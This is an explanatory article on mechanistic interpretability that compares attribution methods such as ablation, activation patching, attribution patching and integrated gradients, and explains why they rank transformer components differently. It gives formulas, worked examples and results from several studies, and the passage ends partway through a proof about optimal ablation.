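# Disagreement between attribution methods about which model components matter

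## What is a component importance ranking, and how is one made?

A component importance ranking is a list of the parts of a neural network, ordered by how much each part contributes to one behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what neural networks compute by examining their internal parts, make these rankings to find where in a model a behaviour comes from. They pick a behaviour, choose a number that measures it (the metric), give every part a score and sort the parts by score. The parts near the top become candidates for a circuit, which is a subset of the parts, with the connections between them, that researchers think produces the behaviour.

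A component is any part of a model that a researcher can score separately, and an attribution method is any procedure that assigns the scores. Several attribution methods are in common use, and they often rank different components highest for the same model and behaviour. A claim about which components matter therefore depends to some degree on the method used.

### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

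Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, each outputting a single number.

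Heads and MLP blocks do not hand their results to the next layer in sealed packets. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, every component adds its output to a shared running sum, the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_{l,h} + \text{MLP}_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream after layer $l$. Any later component takes this sum as its input, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities.

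Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum with one term per component, apart from a normalisation step. Ranking components by these terms is easy but counts only their direct contributions to the logit. A head in an early layer may add nothing to the logit of the right answer and still determine what a later head does. To measure that influence, researchers have to change the component and observe the output, or estimate the effect of doing so.

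The length of the ranking depends on what counts as a component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 156 components in total. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 units when counted by neuron instead of by block. Some researchers score the connections between components instead, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of those.

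### The indirect object identification task

Much of the work on attribution uses a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once, and the plausible wrong one is "John".

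The usual metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, although its average probability was only 49%, since many other words could also follow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that detect that a name should come next. However, the difference also rises when a change only lowers the wrong name's logit.

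Most methods need a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt for comparison, which is a near-copy with a different right answer or none. For example, the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the answer "Mary", and changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John". The two prompts share their grammar, setting and need for a name, so a difference between the two runs must come from which name is repeated.

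In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) instead corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". This leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely, so the logit difference falls to roughly zero, whereas the swap makes it negative. The choice of corruption matters because, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, the corrupted prompt largely defines the task that a researcher is studying.

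### How each method scores a component

The same notation describes all of the methods. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $m(x)$ the metric when the model runs on $x$. Let $a_c(x)$ be the output of component $c$ on $x$, and let $m(x;\, c \leftarrow v)$ be the metric when a researcher replaces that output with $v$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

**Ablation** replaces a component's output with a value that should carry no information about the prompt, and records how far the metric falls:

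$$\text{ablation}(c) = m(x) - m(x;\, c \leftarrow v)$$

The replacement value $v$ may be zero, the component's mean output over a set of reference prompts, its output on a randomly drawn prompt, or a constant tuned by an optimiser. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used the mean over prompts with three unrelated names, which keeps the sentence's grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. Each component needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. Using a mean also requires running the model once on each reference prompt, and using an optimised constant requires a short training run.

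**Activation patching** takes the replacement value from another real prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs: one on the clean prompt with the activations stored, one on the corrupted prompt, and one on the corrupted prompt with a single component's output restored from the store. Patching in this direction is denoising, and it shows what brings the behaviour back. Noising goes the other way, putting a corrupted output into the clean run to find what breaks the behaviour:

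$$\text{denoising}(c) = m(x';\, c \leftarrow a_c(x)) - m(x')$$

$$\text{noising}(c) = m(x) - m(x;\, c \leftarrow a_c(x'))$$

Researchers often divide the result by the gap $m(x) - m(x')$, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the patch accounts for the whole gap. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and restoring one head raises the latter to −2.1. The denoising effect is 1.4, and the normalised score is 1.4 / 7 = 0.2. Patching in either direction takes one forward pass per component, plus the two runs without a patch.

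**Attribution patching** estimates all of those patches at once. The gradient of the metric with respect to a component's output gives the rate at which the metric changes when each number in that output changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the change that a patch would actually make yields a straight-line estimate of the patch's effect. For noising:

$$\text{attribution}(c) = \big(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\big) \cdot \nabla_{a_c} m(x)$$

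For denoising, the researcher takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt instead. A single backward pass, the calculation that supplies gradients during training, produces the gradient for every component, so the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda, who introduced the technique in the post *Attribution Patching*, gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes about 120,000 forward passes, while the estimate takes the equivalent of four. Nanda recommends using the technique to generate hypotheses and then checking them with slower methods.

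**Plain gradient size** uses one prompt instead of two and takes one forward and one backward pass. It scores a component by the length of the metric's gradient with respect to the component's output, $\lVert \nabla_{a_c} m(x) \rVert$, which measures how sensitive the metric is to that output. A head whose output is identical on the clean and corrupted prompts has a patching score of exactly zero, but its gradient may be large because changing that output would change the metric. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the component's output, which gives a linear estimate of the effect of zero ablation.

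**Integrated gradients** replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for scoring inputs such as pixels and words. The paper motivates it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of $x = 0$ and an input of $x = 2$, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a gradient score for $x$ is also zero. The average gradient over the path from 0 to 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

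Hanna and colleagues carried the idea over to the inside of a language model. They blend the clean and corrupted prompts' token vectors in $Z$ steps, run the model on each blend and average the gradients:

$$\text{IG}(c) = \big(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \nabla_{a_c} m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{Z}(x - x')\right)$$

They found that five steps were enough. Another version blends the activations inside the model instead of the inputs, which takes more compute because the procedure has to be repeated for each layer. If the path changes one component's output and nothing upstream of it, the exact integral equals the effect of patching that component. When the path runs through the inputs, all the components change together, so the score no longer equals the effect of any single patch.

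Causal scrubbing, which also replaces activations, tests a stated hypothesis about how a model works and does not produce a ranking.

The table gives the compute needed for one pair of prompts. The last column is for the 156 components of GPT-2 small and counts a backward pass as two forward passes, following Nanda's estimate.

| Method | Passes for $n$ components | GPT-2 small, in forward passes |
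|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $n + 1$ forward | 157 |
| Activation patching, one direction | $n + 2$ forward | 158 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| Plain gradient size | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, 5 steps | about 5 forward and 5 backward, plus 2 forward | about 17 |
| Integrated gradients over activations, 5 steps | about 5 forward and 5 backward per layer, plus 2 forward | about 180 |

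When the units are the heads and MLP blocks of a small model, exact patching is practical and takes no more compute than the slower form of integrated gradients. Estimates are more useful for finer units and bigger models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons, one for each neuron at each token position, when Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them all exactly would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one prompt, which is impractical. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching as a filter, then exactly patch the highest-scoring components. This second step identifies components with inflated scores, but not important ones that the filter scored too low.

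To turn scores into a ranking, researchers average them over many prompt pairs and decide how to treat negative scores. Wang and colleagues found two heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small that lower the logit difference in favor of the right answer, so disrupting them raises it. A ranking by signed score puts these heads at the very bottom, while a ranking by absolute value puts them near the top.

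### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Two numbers recur in comparisons of rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, the version meant here unless the text names another, compares the complete orderings. For $n$ components without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a component's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The Jaccard index compares only the selected sets, for example the top tenth of each list, and divides the number of components in both sets by the number in either. Suppose three methods, P, Q and R, rank six heads as follows.

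| Head | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Four heads move by two places between P and Q, so the squared differences add up to 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. Between P and R the squared differences add up to 20, which gives a correlation of 0.43. But P and R have the same top two heads (a Jaccard index of 1), while P and Q share neither (0). If the researcher selects four heads instead of two, P and Q have the same set (1), while P and R share two of the six heads that appear in either set (0.33).

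Neither a rank correlation nor a Jaccard index means much without its context. When Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the logit difference, only a few heads in the final layers had a large one. Most of a ranking like that orders components whose scores are close to zero, and a rank correlation gives their order as much weight as the order at the top. The Jaccard index leaves out components below a cut-off, but it depends on where the cut-off is, and the overlap expected by chance rises as the sets grow. Two random selections of a tenth of the components have an index of about 0.05, and two random halves about 0.33.

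### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose two methods have produced different rankings of the same model. There are three possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

The methods may have different estimands, meaning that their scores estimate different quantities. Noising and zero ablation have different estimands because they replace the component's value with different values. This difference would remain even with unlimited computing power and prompts. The averaging step can also change the estimand. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but for attribution patching they average the absolute values so that positive and negative estimates do not cancel. A head that raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores 0 under the definition and 1 under the estimate.

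One method may also approximate its estimand badly. Attribution patching and activation patching can share an estimand, the effect of a specified patch, and still give different scores, since one computes the effect and the other extrapolates it along a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the approximation error as the difference between the two:

$$E = \underbrace{m(a + \delta) - m(a)}_{\text{true effect}} - \underbrace{\nabla_a m \cdot \delta}_{\text{estimate}}$$

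where $a$ is the component's output and $\delta$ the change that the patch makes to it. The error is zero if the metric responds to the patch in a straight line, and it can be large where the response curves or flattens.

Finally, every score comes from a finite sample of prompts. Nanda gives an example from the IOI task. "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours it by about 1 logit, a third of the total logit difference of about 3. On a single prompt pair, the score reflects both this bias and the behaviour under study. The bias cancels when the researcher adds the mirrored pair, with the names swapped. Other accidents of wording don't cancel so easily and can only be averaged out with more prompts.

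A researcher can isolate each source of disagreement by holding the other two fixed. Scoring two halves of the prompts with one method shows the sampling error. Running activation patching and attribution patching on the same prompts, in the same direction and with the same averaging, shows the approximation error. If two exact methods still disagree on a sample large enough for each ranking to be stable, they are estimating different quantities, and more computation will not make them agree.

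Published comparisons often vary several of these at once. Mueller and colleagues built circuits from connection scores and measured how far each circuit's behaviour departed from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect match. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 0.02 and attribution patching, which approximates it, scored 0.03. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, exact patching scored 0.49 and attribution patching did much better, at 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it was so slow that they had to use fewer prompts. They also note that it scores connections one at a time, whereas a circuit removes many together. Attribution patching has the same limitation, so this cannot explain the gap by itself. Rerunning both methods on equal samples would show how much of the gap comes from using fewer prompts.

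## How much do the rankings differ?

Comparisons of attribution methods on the same model have ranged from near-perfect agreement to partly reversed rankings. The broadest is by Li and Subramani, who used two fast methods to score every attention head and MLP block in five language models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. Each task had 1,000 prompts for scoring components and 200 others for testing the results.

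One method was EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), using the version of integrated gradients that blends the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. The other was RelP (relevance patching), which also multiplies the change in a component's output by a signal that runs backwards from the metric, but alters how the model's gradients are computed. For example, it treats the attention pattern (the weights that set how much a head takes from each earlier position) as a constant. *RelP* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that RelP scores tracked activation patching on IOI in GPT-2 small more closely than attribution patching scores did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

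### Two fast methods on six tasks

EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same prompt had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. Li and Subramani defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts. These circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56 under EAP-IG and about 0.38 under RelP.

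MLP blocks account for much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top tenth holds 24 components. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, so these circuits were close to a list of the model's MLP blocks whatever the task. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks made up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit for IOI but only 19% of the RelP circuit. The figure of 0.56 therefore partly reflects how regularly EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks at the top.

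Sampling error cannot explain the low correlation, because both methods scored the same prompts. It is harder to tell whether the methods disagree because they estimate different quantities or because they approximate them poorly. Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradient on the corrupted prompt, which estimates the effect of denoising, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients over a path between the two prompts. Holding the attention pattern constant also leaves out any influence a component has by changing where later heads attend. They also correlated EAP-IG's scores with the absolute values of RelP's, so a different treatment of negative scores may have lowered the correlation. They did not compare either ranking with exact patching, so their results don't show which is closer to it.

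*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower comparison that changed only the backward pass. The paper studies how language models grade text, for instance by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, connections between components were scored once with ordinary gradients and once with relevance rules like RelP's. The two sets of top 200 connections had a mean Jaccard index of 0.42, which means that they shared about three-fifths of their members. For random selections of connections, 99% fell below 0.06. The components at the ends of the top connections had a mean index of 0.54. Some of the disagreement may be noise, though on one task in Qwen2.5-7B the index was 0.37 between methods and 0.65 to 0.70 between two halves of the same prompts.

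### Findings that hold under both methods

Li and Subramani also measured how far a task's circuit recurs from one prompt to the next. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $S$ is the circuit for the whole task, reuse is the average share of $C_i$ that also belongs to $S$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Median reuse of heads and MLP blocks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, while for single neurons it was 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. The figure for heads and MLP blocks depends on the threshold. When Li and Subramani counted only those that appeared for every prompt, mean reuse with EAP-IG was 38.5%.

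They then tested whether each circuit is specific to its task. They set the outputs of a task's circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy on that task fell. From this they subtracted the mean fall on the same task when they zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. For heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. The exception was IOI, where removing the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

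Both methods support the general finding that circuits of whole components recur across prompts but are not specific to a task, while circuits of neurons are mostly specific but rarely recur. A claim that a particular head or neuron belongs to a circuit is much less secure.

Two methods can pick largely different neurons and still both find ones that matter. For the same task, the neuron circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had a Jaccard index of only 0.16, but removing either one did similar damage. Li and Subramani measured how much more accuracy the model lost than when they removed a random set of neurons of the same size. The extra loss was 49% of the model's original accuracy for EAP-IG and 50% for RelP. One possible explanation is that many more neurons contribute to each task than fit into a single circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that even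 a single discovery method can find several good circuits for one task, and that their overlap is small and highly variable.

For heads and MLP blocks, the same measure was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP. Some of EAP-IG's apparent advantage may come from removing MLP blocks with the circuit but heads with the random set. The random set is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn from outside it, but this is sometimes impossible. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random set.

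### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, so the two should agree more often than most pairs of methods. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared them in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They corrupted the instructions by, for example, substituting a synonym, reversing a direction ("left" to "right") or deleting the text. The metric was the error in the predicted movement, and the components were layers in the part of the model that generates movements.

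In GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.97. In π0.5 it was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the disagreement came from effects whose direction was reversed. At four layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found strongly negative effects, at least 0.05 in size. Excluding these reversals raised the correlation to only 0.25. The disagreement in π0.5 is probably mostly approximation error, because both methods were meant to measure the same quantity.

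The high figure for GR00T N1.7 needs care too, because Wulff and Cangelosi ran activation patching on only some of the layers and calculated the correlation across layers and corruption types together. Two methods could correlate highly partly because they agree on which corruptions have larger effects, even if they disagree about which layers matter most.

Agreement was also close in a much larger language model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next letter is B, and used both methods to score the model's 5,120 heads. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, and the two lists shared 19 of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150. The correlation between the ranks, however, was only 0.60.

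### Direct contribution and intervention

The sharpest conflict is between patching and a component's direct contribution to the output. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared them in two reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model typically computes its score by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed vector, so the score, like a logit, is a sum with one term per component. Nadaf ranked 64 attention and MLP blocks both by the size of this term and by the effect of noising, which here means replacing a block's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one.

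For one pair of responses in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top three blocks by direct contribution were the MLP blocks of the last three layers, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward. The top three by patching were the MLP blocks of the first two layers, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the attention block of the first layer, at 6.09. The rank correlation between the two rankings over all 64 blocks was −0.45. The average correlation was −0.26 in this model and −0.03 in the second model, ArmoRM, but each average covers only three pairs, which is a very small sample. Nadaf had much more data on direct contributions alone, and found the last MLP block in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category tested, in both models.

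The high patching scores of the early blocks are expected, because every later layer depends on their output. Nadaf attributes the near-zero patching scores of the late blocks to redundancy, where other components compensate when one changes. Redundancy cannot fully explain the score of the last MLP block, because no later component can compensate for it. Apart from normalisation, patching that block should change the reward by exactly the difference between its direct contributions to the two responses. A near-zero effect could mean that the block adds almost the same amount to both scores, or that the patch did not line up two responses of different lengths.

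Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found far better agreement in Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 heads. Their prompts contained 200 letters, either 150 Bs and 50 Cs or the reverse. They studied how the logit difference between two answer words changed when the counts switched. For each of four letter orderings, they drew 500 sets of heads. They added up how much the direct contributions of the heads in each set changed with the counts, and compared the total with the effect of setting all the set's outputs to zero. The two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.94. When they patched in average outputs from the opposite prompts instead of zeroing them, the Pearson correlation was lower, at 0.76 to 0.88.

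Their analysis shows what this agreement depends on. Let $y(x)$ be the logit difference on prompt $x$, and $s_i(x)$ the direct contribution of head $i$. The logit difference after zeroing a set of heads $H$ is

$$y_{H \leftarrow 0}(x) = y(x) - \sum_{i \in H} s_i(x) + \xi_H(x)$$

where $\xi_H(x)$ is whatever the direct contributions fail to account for, such as influence through later components and the effect of normalisation. The two measures agree when $\xi_H$ is nearly the same for both kinds of prompt.

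Methods also agree more easily when they score sets of heads rather than single heads. When all the Bs came before the Cs, zeroing one head removed about 91% of the effect. A set's score in that case depends largely on whether it includes that head, so any method that identifies the head will correlate well with ablation.

### When agreement is high

The table collects the main comparisons. A dash means that the study gives no such figure.

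| Study | Model | Methods compared | Unit scored | Rank correlation | Jaccard index at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pythia-410M | Direct contribution, zero ablation | Sets of heads | 0.87 to 0.94 | – |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | GR00T N1.7 | Attribution patching, activation patching | Layers | 0.97 | – |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | π0.5 | Attribution patching, activation patching | Layers | 0.10 | – |
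| Pinier and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Attribution patching, activation patching | Heads | 0.60 | 0.90 (top 20) |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary gradients, relevance rules | Connections | – | 0.42 (top 200) |
| Li and Subramani | Five models | EAP-IG, RelP | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.36 | 0.23 (top tenth) |
| Nadaf | Skywork reward model | Direct contribution, noising | Attention and MLP blocks | −0.26 | 0 (top 3, one pair) |

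Direct contribution appears at both ends of the table, possibly because the two studies were designed differently. Li and colleagues measured the change in each head's contribution between matched prompts, so anything a head added to both cancelled out. They also intervened only at the last token position, which leaves fewer indirect routes to the output. Nadaf replaced each block's output at every position, so a change in the first layer could reach the reward through all the later ones. Direct contribution seems to predict an intervention's effect well when the intervention has few indirect routes to the output.

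For attribution patching, agreement depends heavily on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi tested two robot-control models with the same benchmark and the same kinds of corruption, and found agreement of 0.97 in one and 0.10 in the other. Zhang and Wang likewise predicted that, on IOI, the error of attribution patching would be large in Pythia-410M and small in GPT-2. A successful check in one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Pinier and colleagues validated attribution patching on one model and then used it on 16 more, and they acknowledge this limit.

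### Overall correlation and the top of the list

Pinier and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60, close to the highest that Li and Subramani found in two Llama models, where it ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 across tasks. But in the first study both methods put almost the same components at the top, while in the second the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.15 to 0.45.

Rank correlation and overlap among the top components can disagree much more when there are more components than in the earlier example with six heads. Suppose two methods rank 100 components identically, except that the top five on each list are in places 6 to 10 on the other, in the same order. Ten components differ by five places each, so the squared differences add up to 250 and the rank correlation is 1 − 1,500/999,900, or 0.998, yet the two top fives have no members in common. If instead the top ten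 match exactly and the other 90 components are in unrelated orders, the expected rank correlation is only 0.27.

The second situation is common because tiny errors can reorder the many components that score near zero. In Llama-3.1-70B, complete agreement on the top 150 heads and none on the rest would give a rank correlation of about 0.09. The actual correlation was 0.60, so the two methods also partly agreed on the thousands of lower-ranked heads.

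Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, since a few very large scores can dominate it. That is how it could reach 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B while the rank correlation was 0.60. For one pair of responses in ArmoRM, Pearson's correlation was 0.42 and the rank correlation was 0.13. Nadaf attributes this gap to single extreme components among the 64.

The right measure of agreement depends on what a researcher wants to claim. To find components that matter, a researcher only needs the methods to agree on the highest-ranked ones. Pinier and colleagues used a patching-based ranking in this way. When they zeroed the top 125 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, 2.4% of the total, accuracy on a four-option version of the task fell from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Claiming that a component does not matter also requires the methods to agree on the low scores, and a large overlap among the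 top 20 heads is no evidence of that.

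## Why does the replacement value in an ablation change the ranking?

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so an ablation has to replace the output with another value. Researchers who choose different replacements are estimating different quantities, and they can rank the same heads differently even when they use the same prompts and metric.

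### What each replacement removes

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides ablations into total and partial ones. In a total ablation, the replacement value is independent of the current prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt. In a partial ablation, the replacement value still depends on the prompt.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What stays or enters |
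|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The component's average output and its variation between prompts | Nothing from the component |
| Mean | Average output over reference prompts | Variation between prompts | The average output |
| Resample | Output on a randomly drawn prompt | Information about the current prompt | Specific information about another prompt |
| Counterfactual | Output on a matched prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share, and the matched prompt's own details |
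| Optimal | A constant fitted to do the least damage | Variation between prompts | The constant that best suits the rest of the model |

Only counterfactual ablation, which is the same operation as noising, is partial, because it changes only what differs between two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping component outputs between them finds components that handle the leader's identity, but misses those that recognise that the answer should be a country. Zero ablation would affect both kinds.

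Mean ablation similarly depends on the reference prompts, and a poorly chosen average can leak information. Li and Janson average each component's output separately at every token position. Only the longest prompts in the IOI data reach the last positions, so an average there could be one prompt's own output. They pool the later positions to avoid this.

Even zero ablation can be implemented incorrectly. An attention block's output projection matrix mixes the results of its heads before they are added to the residual stream, so a researcher has to zero a head before that step to isolate it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared this correct version with a naive one on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. This disagreement is a bug, which a researcher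 should rule out before looking for other explanations.

### How zero and mean ablation can reverse an order

Suppose a model's output is $P + 3Q$, where component $P$ is always 10 and component $Q$ is +1 or −1 equally often. The output is then either 13 or 7.

Zeroing $P$ changes the output by 10, and zeroing $Q$ changes it by 3. With mean ablation, $P$ keeps its value of 10, so the output does not change. The mean of $Q$ is 0, so the output again changes by 3. Zero ablation ranks $P$ first and mean ablation ranks $Q$ first.

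Both calculations are correct. $P$ supplies most of the output, while $Q$ supplies all of the difference in output between prompts. A researcher should look at $Q$ to learn why the model answers differently on two prompts, and at $P$ to learn which parts the model can't run without.

The same reasoning works for any component. Let $\mu$ be its average output and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the average squared distance from $\mu$. The average squared size of the change that each ablation makes to the output is then

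$$\text{zero: } \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

Resampling produces an average squared change of twice the variance because it replaces one random draw with another, and both vary. In the example, the term $3Q$ has a variance of 9. Resampling changes it by 6 half of the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the average squared change is 18.

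These formulas describe how much an ablation changes a component, but they don't measure the damage to the model's answer, because later layers don't respond in proportion to the change. They do suggest that zero and mean ablation should give similar rankings when components average close to zero, and different ones when some components have large averages and others don't.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven language models and found that zero and mean ablation agreed more closely when average activations were near zero. For each of 67 points of English grammar, they identified the 1% of units in the residual stream that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated those units and measured the drop in accuracy, or how often the model preferred the grammatical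 sentence. In five models, the average activations were close to zero, so the two replacement values were almost the same, and the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a Pearson correlation of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, where the averages often differ from zero.

### A head that matters under only one ablation

A 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows how much a conclusion can depend on the replacement value. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a layer's activations into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one kind of text. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find which attention head drove the feature, the researcher ablated heads in the same layer one at a time on 2,000 prompts containing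 a repeated token.

| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looks like the source of the feature. Under mean ablation, ablating a head never reduces the feature, and the head with the largest effect is one that had almost no effect under zero ablation. The two methods sometimes agree. Ablating head 6 reduced another feature by about 30% under both.

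The researcher took the mean over the same 2,000 prompts, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 signals a repetition on every one of them, its average output carries some of that signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that zero ablation produced a false result and mean ablation corrected it. An average over ordinary text would have been a useful third test. The experiment also covers just one layer of one model, and the percentages come from a single run.

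### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson split the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component supplied about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from misleading information in the replacement value. That value may make the model respond as if to a different prompt, or it may conflict with information from other components and put later layers in states that never occurred in training.

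For example, suppose a model must give a different answer to each of two equally common prompts, and relies entirely on one component to tell the prompts apart. Without that information, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other prompt, the model is certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. The component supplied the same information in both cases, so the difference in loss comes entirely from spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads the model.

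Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probabilities for the next token on prompt $x$, and $p(x;\, c \leftarrow v)$ the probabilities after replacing component $c$ with $v$. The loss from a constant replacement $v$ is

$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}_x \, D\big(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(x;\, c \leftarrow v)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value that makes $L$ smallest.

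No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better, and the proof is short. Let $V$ be any such replacement, fixed or random. Because $V$ is independent of $x$, knowing that $V = v$ tells us nothing about the prompt, so the expected loss in that case is just $L(v)$. Averaging over $V$ gives

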